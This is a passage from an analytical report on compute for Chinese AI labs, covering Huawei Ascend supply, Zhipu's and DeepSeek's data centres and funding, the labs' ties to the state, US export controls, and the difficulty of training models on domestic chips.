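The chips may also be outdated by the time they are in use. The data centre could open in part in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Liang told investors that the 950 would be good this year and acceptable next year, but probably too power-hungry after that. DeepSeek might accept the electricity bill because it can't get enough better chips. Liang expected limited production capacity to hold Chinese labs back through 2028, though probably not five years from now.

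### Zhipu's gigawatt

Zhipu appears to have many more Chinese chips than DeepSeek. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Zhipu had finished building a "1GW-class" data centre that uses only Chinese chips, and that part of it was already running. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) adds that Zhipu has several other clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Zhipu has a strong reason to buy Chinese chips because it has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it.

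In August, Zhipu switched on more than 50,000 additional Chinese chips for inference, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026). Its API had gained about 2 million registered users since early July. On 31 July, Zhipu had reopened previously restricted sales of its coding subscription at a higher price.

The number of chips a gigawatt can support depends on the type of chip. At Huawei's Horinger site, 170 megawatts support 81,000 H100e. The table scales that ratio to a gigawatt, and does the same for the VNET campus and for a future Horinger building where Epoch AI expects 950DTs.

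| Ratio taken from | H100e per megawatt | H100e in a gigawatt | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger today (910B and 910C) | 476 | About 475,000 | 54% |
| VNET campus (910C) | 557 | About 555,000 | 63% |
| Future Horinger building (950DT) | 274 | About 275,000 | 31% |

Zhipu almost certainly doesn't have enough chips to fill the site. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, that would take about 620,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 combined. Those chips would equal more than half of the Chinese-made compute that ChinaTalk counted in the country in spring 2026. At Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, a gigawatt would cost about $38 billion, five times what DeepSeek raised.

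Zhipu might not rely on Huawei alone. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reports that Zhipu also bought XCore Sigma, whose software helps AI programs run on chips from different makers. But 475,000 H100e would be over 40% of what all Chinese chipmakers are expected to produce in 2026.

The "1GW-class" label therefore probably describes the power the site can eventually use, and most of the space for chips is probably still empty. At Horinger's power per chip, the 50,000 chips from August would need about 80 megawatts, or 8% of a gigawatt, and they may not be at this site. If they are 910Bs or 910Cs, they come to between 18,000 and 39,000 H100e, which is a lot for a start-up and more than twice DeepSeek's Huawei allotment.

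Chang's account of the data centre comes from unnamed people, and Zhipu didn't immediately respond to her questions. Zhipu's shares rose 37% on the day she reported it, after falling more than 40% in the previous week. Investors have good reason to ask how many chips are installed, because that limits how much training the data centre can do.

Other companies are also building data centers faster than Huawei can make chips. DeepSeek's site should reach a gigawatt as well, and its planned 160,000 950DTs would use just over a quarter of that power. If DeepSeek filled the rest with 950DTs, Zhipu filled its site at Horinger's ratio, and the VNET campus grew as projected, the three sites would take about a million H100e, more than Huawei's output for all of 2026.

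### What officials do

Chinese officials influence demand for domestic chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology before August 2025, when the company delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. They have also asked companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary. They have refused to admit the H200s in Hong Kong, which makes the queue for Huawei's chips much longer, since matching the arithmetic speed of those H200s would take about 1.2 million Ascend 950s.

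The evidence that officials ration the Ascends themselves is much weaker. The most direct clue is a Bloomberg report, relayed by Channel Insider, that DeepSeek asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to speed up its deliveries. DeepSeek evidently believed that officials could influence Huawei. But the request suggests that the company didn't already have official priority, even though a national AI investment fund had put money into it in May. The officials' response isn't known.

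None of the reports on DeepSeek, Zhipu or the platforms describes a ministry quota or a priority list for Ascend buyers. Either could still exist, because Chinese ministries often give companies guidance in private. In the transcript, Liang says his allotment was small because of Huawei's capacity, the price and the platforms' greater need, and doesn't mention officials. He might have avoided the subject in front of investors, though he was candid enough to mention non-compliant chips.

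Zhipu's larger supply has simpler explanations than favouritism because of its local-government shareholders. Zhipu has more trouble buying American chips, so it had more reason to order Chinese ones, while DeepSeek was spending most of its money on Nvidia hardware. Some of Zhipu's 50,000 chips may also come from makers other than Huawei.

### Start-ups that rent from their rivals

The shortage is most dangerous for Moonshot and MiniMax, the two start-ups that Ho expects to depend on renting compute from their rivals. DeepSeek builds all its own clusters, according to Liang, and Zhipu has tens of thousands of Chinese chips.

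Money won't solve this quickly. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round. That would buy about 94,000 950DTs at September's price, but if the wait is more than a year, an order placed now wouldn't arrive until 2028 or close to it. Moonshot has already run short at least once, in July 2026, when it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

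Platforms earn money by renting out chips, so they have no reason to turn start-ups away while they have chips to spare. But when Alibaba's own models need the same chips, it has to choose between renting them to Moonshot and running Qwen. A start-up can do little about that choice except sign a long lease before it needs one. Independent rental companies are an alternative, but they are also waiting for Huawei's chips. Data centres abroad were the other alternative, but the American rule of November 2026 has made them harder to use.

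Liang thinks China has too many companies building large models, which spreads its compute thinly. He expects only three or four serious competitors to remain. If he is right, start-ups that own few chips will find it hardest to stay in the field, however good their models are.

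## What ties to the state give a lab and what they cost

Ties to the state bring Chinese labs money, premises, customers and meetings with officials. There is little evidence that they help labs get more accelerators when Huawei can't supply enough, and data centres that take public money now can't use Nvidia chips.

State affiliation can mean that a lab started in a university, has state shareholders, belongs to the state, or sells to government bodies. Many labs have more than one of these ties, and Zhipu has all of them except state ownership.

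### University origin

Tsinghua researchers founded Zhipu in 2019, according to The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on its Hong Kong listing, also mentions the company's "deep roots" in the university. Zhipu got mostly people and research from Tsinghua. Tang Jie, one of the founders, is a Tsinghua professor who led the Wu Dao project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), so he worked on very large models earlier than almost anyone in China.

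Zhipu, rather than Tsinghua, paid for the computing power when researchers from both trained GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, in 2022. The training used 768 Nvidia A100s (roughly 250 H100e) for about two months. Tsinghua doesn't control Zhipu. Before Zhipu's listing, a group of founders and their companies that had agreed to vote together held about 33% of the shares.

iFlytek has a similar history. Liu Qingfeng started it in Hefei in 1999 while he was a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China, and the university's speech research became its first product.

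Labs without a formal university origin also recruit from these departments. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and worked on Wu Dao. So although a university origin helps a lab in its first years, it doesn't set Zhipu far apart from its rivals today.

### State shareholders

State money is so common in Chinese technology that having some does little to distinguish a company. Chen (2026) reports in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Much state money reaches start-ups through privately managed funds, so a lab whose registered shareholders are all private may still be spending it.

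Zhipu's state investors are mostly cities. In March 2025, funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of about 1.8 billion yuan. In July, two Shanghai state investors, Pudong Venture Capital and Zhangjiang Group, agreed to invest another 1 billion, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025). The combined 2.8 billion yuan is about a third of the 8.4 billion that Zhipu raised before its listing. Alibaba and Tencent are also shareholders.

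That money was important to Zhipu in 2025, when it was spending about 270 million yuan a month on research and development. It couldn't have paid for the chips Zhipu has now. At the September 2026 price of an Ascend 950DT, 2.8 billion yuan buys about 11,000 chips, or 5,600 H100e. Zhipu switched on more than 50,000 Chinese chips in August alone.

Zhipu has also raised money from the stock market. Its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 brought in HK$4.35 billion, and in June it planned to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). The Shanghai sale alone would bring in more than five times what the four cities invested.

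Besides cash, city governments offer office space, faster logistics, limited amounts of compute and telecom capacity, and access to city and provincial leaders, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from the Shanghai AI conference in July. Companies often describe the access to leaders as the most valuable part. Superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability, so these leaders have reasons to help a promising lab whether or not they own shares in it.

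Zhipu gets a good deal of official attention. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents the company's listing as a milestone for the city. In Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, thanked the Hong Kong government and Cyberport, a government-owned technology park where Zhipu has a base, for their support. Neither statement mentions chips.

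### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until 2026. It then raised more than 150 billion yuan in two rounds a few months apart, and the state's share of the new money grew from almost nothing to more than a quarter.

Before DeepSeek's first funding round, there was speculation that the state's main chip investor, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), would lead it. Instead, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave details of the second round in October, and the Chinese technology news site Zhidongxi published a longer summary of them. The table combines these reports with company-registry data from Yicai Global's *China's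 DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

| Billion yuan | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | Just over 50 | 105.5 |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 400 | About 615 |
| Liang Wenfeng | About 20 | Not reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| China Mobile | None reported | About 8 |
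| CITIC Securities | None reported | About 8 |
| All state investors | 2% of the total | 27% of the total |

Two per cent of the first round is 1 billion yuan, exactly what the national AI fund invested, so the fund was probably the only significant state investor in that round. China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life also joined in the second round. Zhidongxi puts the state's share of the two rounds combined at about 19%.

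That isn't the state's share of DeepSeek. The second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of the company. If their stakes are in proportion to their contributions, the state investors own about:

27% × 17.3% ≈ 4.7% of DeepSeek

The national fund's first billion adds about 0.2%, for a total of roughly 5%. The state's share could be somewhat higher, because it isn't clear whether the 27% includes SMIC, which is partly state-owned and also invested. It could also be lower, since securities firms such as CITIC sometimes invest their clients' money.

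The label "partly state-owned" is accurate for DeepSeek but easy to misread. Graylin and colleagues described the company as "partially state-owned" in the summer, when the only known state stake was about 0.25%. They add that its valuation depends on an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. Investors may well expect that, but the expectation has little to do with how many shares the state owns.

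Votes matter more than shares in DeepSeek's case. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure*, reported that its first funding round had unusual terms. Investors had to put their capital into a limited partnership managed by Liang, so he makes the decisions and they supply the money, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). They gave up their votes and promised not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists its shares earlier. Only the national AI fund was exempt from these terms.

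The fund's 0.25% stake is too small to decide any vote. As a direct shareholder, though, it can attend shareholder meetings and has some rights to see company records. Tencent has neither right, although it invested ten times as much in that round. The second round also went through a partnership, and if Liang manages that one too, China Mobile has no more say than any other investor.

Officials can influence a company without owning shares. They had already encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips before August 2025, when it had no outside investors. Even a very small stake can come with formal rights. A state-owned investor has held 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing company since 2021 and appoints one of that company's directors. The state now owns a larger percentage of DeepSeek than of ByteDance, but it has a clearer formal right to take part in ByteDance's decisions.

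State investors haven't stopped DeepSeek from buying American chips. DeepSeek doubled the size of its second round partly because Nvidia chips had become expensive and partly to have a reserve in case the AI boom ends. During the four months of fundraising, the price of a server with eight B300s rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. Even if DeepSeek spent all 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would get only about 44,000 GPUs.

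SMIC and CXMT both invested in DeepSeek, as did CXMT's chairman, which might eventually help with its chip supply. Huawei has reportedly asked some buyers to find their own HBM. If it asked DeepSeek to do the same, DeepSeek would be well placed because CXMT is a shareholder. But no supply agreement has become public, and so far the investors have only provided money.

### Public status and public computing

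Public laboratories depend on the state much more directly. The Shanghai city government backs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and BAAI began in 2018 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is a government research institute best known for its computers. These institutes get salaries, buildings and machines from public budgets and don't have to persuade investors that a model will make money.

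Their machines have been modest by current standards. Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain II, which dates from 2020, has 4,096 of Huawei's original Ascend 910 chips, or about 1,000 H100e. Huawei used half of it in 2021 to train the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α, and Baidu used it later that year for part of the training of a 260-billion-parameter Ernie model. Both are private companies, so a lab didn't have to belong to the state to use one of the country's best public machines. Peng Cheng has planned a successor about sixteen times as fast, but it would probably still have less compute than Zhipu's 50,000 Chinese chips.

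The state-owned telecom companies are in a stronger position because they own large data centres, which they also rent out. China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips. Its model team doesn't have to rent computing power from a competitor, as Moonshot and MiniMax do, but it has to compete with the company's paying customers for the same machines.

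Labs outside the public sector can get subsidised compute through vouchers, which refund part of the rental cost. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers in July 2025, along with smaller sums for using models and buying training data. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year in "training vouchers" (训力券). They cover up to half the cost of a rental contract, or 60% for a start-up, capped at 10 million yuan per recipient.

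These programmes are too small to matter much to a leading lab. Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, so Shenzhen's maximum grant would have covered less than 0.5% of it. If Shanghai had spent its whole 600 million on 950DTs at the September 2026 price, it would have got about 2,400 chips, or 1,200 H100e. Vouchers are more useful to a small company that wants to adapt an existing model and needs a few dozen chips for a month.

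Public money comes with conditions about chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Chinese government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on the others. In 2024 Beijing's city government had already set a goal of making the city's AI computing infrastructure fully Chinese by 2027. It also offered subsidies to companies that bought Chinese accelerators.

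Provinces with many data centres use electricity prices for the same purpose. By late 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that run on Chinese chips. The saving is small next to the cost of the hardware. Huawei's 170-megawatt site at Horinger would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full power. At an assumed 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, halving the bill would save about 450 million yuan a year, or 1% of the site's estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Private companies can also claim the discount, so it doesn't depend on ties to the state.

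The rule on state-funded data centres affects public institutes most. A lab that depends on a public computing centre has to make its software work on Huawei's chips, while a private lab can use any Nvidia chips it can get. It is less clear whether a data centre counts as state-funded when some of its owner's shareholders are state companies. DeepSeek's plans to buy Nvidia servers after taking 28 billion yuan from state investors suggest that officials don't apply the rule that broadly.

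### Government contracts

Zhipu's local-government backers have helped it win contracts with state-owned enterprises that want customised AI systems, according to The Exchange Asia. The company also sells to public bodies directly. One of its systems monitors bus traffic for a city and estimates arrival times.

These contracts don't pay for much model development. Zhipu's total revenue in 2024, from public and private customers, was 312 million yuan. Its gross profit was 176 million, equal to 8% of its research and development spending that year. iFlytek, which has sold speech and education software to schools and public bodies for years, probably earned somewhat more from large models. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan ranked a Shenzhen-listed company founded in 1999, which fits iFlytek, first by large-model revenue in 2024, with about 440 million yuan, and Zhipu second.

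State contracts save Zhipu compute when the customer runs the model on its own hardware. About 84% of Zhipu's 2024 revenue came from models installed on customers' hardware. A state-owned bank or ministry that wants to keep its data in-house buys the servers, finds the chips and runs the model, so Zhipu doesn't need to provide any inference capacity. This advantage has shrunk as Zhipu's business has moved toward online subscriptions and its API, which nearly 7 million people had registered to use by August 2026, because Zhipu has to supply the chips for those users.

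A record of public-sector work can also help a lab persuade officials that the lab is important. Outsiders cannot measure this effect, and the Chinese state buys from almost every large developer, including Alibaba and Baidu.

### The price abroad

The clearest drawback of closeness to the state is Zhipu's place on the US Entity List. On 16 January 2025, the US export-control agency BIS added Zhipu and nine subsidiaries. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives the grounds in one sentence, which states that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research." The notice doesn't name a project or a military customer, and it doesn't mention Tsinghua or Zhipu's shareholders.

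Since then, suppliers have needed a licence to send Zhipu anything covered by American export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A committee with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) calls the listing a "double-edged effect" of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. That reading is reasonable, though the published grounds for the listing don't prove it. BIS has also listed other developers with strong state ties. It added iFlytek in 2019, citing its part in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and BAAI in March 2025, citing military uses of its work. But Washington is also suspicious of private companies. Graylin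 and colleagues report that Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to get off American lists, and that removal from such lists was the request they heard most often from Chinese contacts in Shanghai.

Zhipu plays down the damage. When BIS announced the decision, the company said it had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Before its share sale, it told investors that it hadn't relied on anything covered by American export rules between 2022 and mid-2025. This seems to conflict with its paying for training on Nvidia's A100s in 2022. Renting the machines, as Zhipu does for much of its compute, could explain this, because American rules didn't treat a rental as an export. Zhipu also had an interest in reassuring buyers of its shares.

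Because of the listing, Zhipu has since missed at least one opportunity. When BIS began to approve Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200, it kept its presumption against sales to Zhipu. The loss was fairly small, since the Chinese government held up most of those chips, but it would be much larger if China allowed them in freely.

The listing doesn't seem to have put off foreign customers at first. Zhipu's revenue from installing models in Malaysia and Singapore grew from 1 million yuan in all of 2024 to 18 million in the first half of 2025, straight after the listing, when it made up 11% of the company's revenue from installed models. These amounts are small, and Southeast Asian governments are more relaxed about Chinese technology than those in Europe or the United States, so the growth is encouraging for only part of the world market.

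Graylin and colleagues say that central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can become a liability there. They also found that Chinese customers pay little for text and general assistants, so international demand has become the main source of growth. A lab that depends on foreign revenue may lose more by having a city fund as a shareholder than it gains from the fund's money.

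### Testing whether ties bring compute

If the state steers compute toward labs close to it, strongly tied labs should have more compute than weakly tied ones with similar resources. The table lists the compute that outsiders can trace to some developers. Most figures leave out Nvidia chips and capacity rented abroad, and the older ones are probably lower than current levels.

| Developer | Main ties to the state | Known compute | H100e |
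|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 1% state stake in a Beijing subsidiary | About 160,000 Ascend 910Cs (possibly its own), plus rented chips abroad | 123,000 in China |
| Zhipu | Tsinghua origin, city funds, public customers | Over 50,000 Chinese chips | 18,000–39,000 |
| Meituan | None of importance | Over 50,000 Chinese chips | About 18,000 |
| DeepSeek, spring 2026 | None until the national fund invested | 16,000 Ascend 950s, plus Nvidia chips | 8,000 without Nvidia |
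| iFlytek | University origin, China Mobile as a shareholder, public customers | 10,000-chip Ascend cluster from 2023 | Up to 3,500 |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Public institute | 4,096 Ascend 910s from 2020 | About 1,000 |
| Moonshot, MiniMax | Few direct ties | Mostly rented | Unknown |

The table shows no simple relationship between a developer's ties to the state and its compute. The developer with the most compute has weak ties, the public laboratory has the least compute, and Zhipu and Meituan have similar amounts despite very different relations with the state. The table omits Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI because there are no good figures for them. It is enough to rule out a very strong effect but not a moderate one, because it covers few developers and the estimates vary in quality.

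Capital explains the top of the table better than ties to the state do. At the end of 2025, ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan on data centres and other equipment in 2026, slightly more than DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds combined. Zhipu and MiniMax are easier to compare because both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu, the better-connected of the two, has tens of thousands of Chinese chips, while MiniMax rents its compute. Capital may also explain that difference. Zhipu's market value was $95 billion in mid-June and MiniMax's was $17.7 billion, according to Jiang, so Zhipu could raise several times as much by selling the same percentage of its shares.

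Ordering early also matters when the wait for new chips is more than a year, because a company that orders early gets chips early, whoever its shareholders are. iFlytek had committed to Huawei by 2023, when the two built a 10,000-chip cluster and most of iFlytek's rivals were still buying Nvidia. Zhipu has had a reason to order Chinese chips since at least January 2025. The platforms' rush for the Ascend 950PR came in spring 2026.

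Being cut off from Nvidia is the hardest factor to separate from state favour, because ties to the state may have helped cause it. Zhipu's and iFlytek's closeness to the government probably made an Entity Listing more likely, and the listing then pushed them toward Huawei. Labs with strong state ties would therefore tend to have more Ascends than otherwise similar rivals even if Huawei ignored political connections. This looks like a benefit if only Chinese chips are counted, but it can be a loss once all chips are included, because DeepSeek and ByteDance have Nvidia hardware that Zhipu can't buy directly.

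The H200 imports are the one known case in which Chinese officials have influenced who gets chips. They were reportedly willing to let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some for training, though none of the three had much state ownership at the time. The officials seem to have chosen the companies with the largest needs or the strongest models, not the ones in which the state had invested most. American rules excluded Zhipu, so this case doesn't show how the officials would have treated it.

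DeepSeek's dealings with Huawei come closest to a before-and-after comparison of how state investment affects chip supply. DeepSeek received its 16,000 chips before it had any state shareholder, and the national fund's billion yuan evidently didn't get it priority for the 160,000 it wanted next.

The weak effect makes sense given what each part of the state controls. City and provincial governments can help a company build a data centre quickly by providing land, power connections and permits. Zhipu may have had this help with its gigawatt site, though no one has reported it. But companies are short of chips, not land and power, and Huawei has commercial reasons to serve the big platforms before a start-up backed by a city fund.

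A stronger test of whether state backing gets a lab chips sooner will come in 2027. State investors put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek's second round, far more than in the first, and they include two of the telecom operators whose data centres Huawei supplies. If DeepSeek gets its 160,000 chips well ahead of other customers who ordered at the same time, state backing will be a plausible reason. But DeepSeek will also have more money and a much larger order than it had in the spring, and either could explain the early delivery.

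## Training and running models on domestic chips

A lab that obtains Ascend chips still has to make its software run well on them. Chinese labs have largely managed this for inference. DeepSeek now serves users on Ascend 950DTs, and each chip delivers between a third and two-fifths of the performance DeepSeek gets from a rival chip, probably Nvidia's B200. Training is further behind. Huawei and a few other companies say they have trained large models entirely on Chinese chips, but DeepSeek tried and failed in 2025, and the leading labs probably still do most of their biggest training runs on Nvidia hardware.

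### What moving a model involves

Researchers usually write models in PyTorch, a programming framework, as a chain of operators such as matrix multiplications. Each operator needs a kernel, a small program written for the particular chip. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch finds kernels in CUDA. On an Ascend, an add-on called torch_npu matches each operator to a kernel in CANN, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). If CANN has a good kernel for every operator, researchers hardly have to change the model's code.

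If an operator has no kernel of its own, the software builds it from simpler operators. Each of these writes its result to memory for the next one to read, so the chip spends most of its time moving data. On AMD's MI355X accelerator, for example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro generated only one or two tokens a second for each user when it was released in April 2026. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a more than 100-fold improvement within 26 days, almost all of it because AMD engineers replaced these makeshift operators with proper kernels.

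An existing kernel can also give wrong results. One Nvidia software package was written for models whose internal data comes in rows of 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro uses rows of 7,168. Nvidia engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for over a week the package ran V4 Pro without an error message and produced nonsense.

Kernels for an Ascend have to be written differently from kernels for a GPU because the chip has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for operations on individual numbers, such as scaling. Each kind of core runs its own code, so the programmer has to divide the work and keep both busy. Optimizations that depend on Nvidia's hardware don't carry over. To train its V3 model in 2024, for example, DeepSeek used a low-level Nvidia language to reserve 20 of the 132 processing units in each H800 for communication, whereas an Ascend 950 has a separate engine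 for communication.

Chips in a cluster exchange results through a communication library, which is NCCL for Nvidia and HCCL for Huawei. The two libraries offer similar functions, so switching between them is easy, but making the exchange fast takes more work. Huawei's main method is to combine communication and arithmetic in a single kernel, so that a chip can start on the first tokens while others are still arriving. DeepSeek's V4 has such a kernel, which processes the experts in small waves. DeepSeek calculates that this kernel could run V4 Flash's mixture-of-experts layers up to 1.92 times as fast as a simple kernel. The simple kernel must therefore spend about 48% of its time on communication (1 − 1/1.92).

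Until this year, number formats made DeepSeek's models harder to run on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek trained and released V3 and R1 in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910 series doesn't support. *Deploying DeepSeek R1 on Huawei Ascend 910B*, a guide for engineers on besthub.dev, converts R1 to a 16-bit format. This doubles the model to about 1.4 terabytes, which takes 32 chips, and the conversion has to run on hardware that supports FP8. For CloudMatrix, Huawei's engineers converted R1 to 8-bit integers. These keep the model small but cover a narrower range of values, so the engineers have to choose the scale of each group of numbers carefully to preserve accuracy. The Ascend 950 supports FP8, and DeepSeek had prepared for it. In August 2025 the company said it had designed the number format of its V3.1 model for the next generation of Chinese chips.

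Finally, a training run has to survive broken chips. The software regularly saves the whole state of the model, and after a failure it restarts from the last save. Saving often wastes time, and saving rarely means repeating more work after each failure. An old rule from supercomputing gives the best compromise:

best interval between saves = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

Meta's Llama 3.1 training run stopped about every three hours. At that rate, if saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between saves is 19 minutes, and saving and redoing lost work take up about 10% of the time. If failures are twice as frequent, that share rises to about 15%. Neither figure includes the time to find the fault and restart. Supernodes risk the higher failure rate because they contain thousands of extra optical modules.

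### Why training is harder to move than inference

A finished model's parameters don't change, so engineers can tune a few kernels for it and use them for months, as Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the state-backed CCID institute, notes in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026). Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. This requires a second set of kernels, and the chips have to keep the forward pass's results in memory until the backward pass has used them. Researchers also keep changing the model's design, and each new operator needs fast kernels before they can try it at scale.

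Mistakes are also harder to notice in training than in inference. A team can check a served model by comparing its answers with those of the same model on Nvidia chips. In a training run, an inaccurate kernel may do no visible harm for days and then make the run unstable, by which time many other things could have caused the instability. Broken chips are easier to work around in inference, because an operator can send a user's request to another group of chips. Peng Li, the chief technology officer of the chip designer MetaX, says in *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) that China can broadly build clusters of about 10,000 chips, but that keeping a network stable at 100,000 is far harder.

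Reinforcement learning falls in between, because most of its computation is inference. A lab could generate the model's attempts on Ascends and update the parameters on Nvidia chips. However, rounding differs slightly between the two kinds of chip, and small differences between the model that makes the attempts and the one that learns from them can destabilise training. To avoid this, DeepSeek wrote its own kernels for V4 that give bitwise identical results in training and inference. That would be much harder across two makes of chip.

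### Models trained on Ascends

The table shows the best-known cases. In most of them the only evidence is the developer's own account.

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Efficiency | Work done on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend 910Bs | 30% of peak speed | All training stages |
| Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | 72 billion | Ascends | 35% better than before tuning | All, though critics disputed its origin |
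| iFlytek's Spark X1.5 (2025) | 293 billion | Ascends, on clusters descended from Feixing No. 1 | 84–93% of a similar Nvidia cluster | All |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image (2026) | 16 billion | Ascend 910Bs | Not published | All |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | Ascends and other Chinese makes | Not published | Inference; training chips not stated |

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) is the most informative case. Huawei's engineers simulated many versions of the model and chose one that suited the chips. They then reduced the time chips spent waiting for each other and the memory each chip needed. Training started at 18.9% of peak speed on about 4,000 chips, processing 0.61 million tokens a second, and reached 30% on about 6,000 chips, processing 1.46 million. Meta got roughly 40% from its H100s with Llama 3.1, though that model isn't a mixture of experts and needs less communication between chips.

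Even after this work, the cluster was too slow to train a leading model. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At 1.46 million tokens a second, the cluster would take about 260 days to process that many, even with no failures.

Huawei used some of the same methods for the much smaller *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), along with a design that spreads tokens more evenly over the chips, cutting the imbalance by more than half. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that the model's parameters looked suspiciously like those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied building on another company's model. Copying parameters from an existing model would have saved much of the training that Huawei says it did on Ascends.

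iFlytek and Huawei started Feixing No. 1, their 10,000-chip cluster, in October 2023. Zhou and She report that it first trained at about 30% of the efficiency of an Nvidia cluster of similar size, and that better operators and ways of dividing the work raised this to between 84% and 93%. In effect, software nearly tripled the cluster's output. These percentages aren't shares of peak speed. If the Nvidia cluster reached 40% of its peak and the two had similar peaks, Feixing No. 1 would be at 34–37%, a little above Pangu Ultra MoE.

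Zhipu and Huawei trained GLM-Image entirely on Ascend chips, but it is an image generator with about a fiftieth of GLM-5's parameters. Zhipu described using Chinese chips for GLM-5's inference, and some commentators overstated this by writing that it had also trained the model on them. The largest publicly known training run on Chinese chips is still Meituan's LongCat 2.0.

Nobody has reported comparable detail about how efficiently Meituan's chips ran, but the run is strong evidence that Chinese hardware can train a large model. Labs that start from someone else's model have an easier route. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training (the stages after pre-training) that adjusts all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 models on an Ascend supernode. This needs far less compute than pre-training.

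### DeepSeek's failed run

Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2, the successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in August 2025 that the company had run into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they never completed a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference. According to the same report, these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May release, and data labelling also took longer than expected.

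The sources were anonymous and didn't say exactly what went wrong. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links and weak software in general. The number format may have contributed, because DeepSeek had built its training methods around FP8 and would have had to use 16-bit numbers on the 910 series, which take twice the memory.

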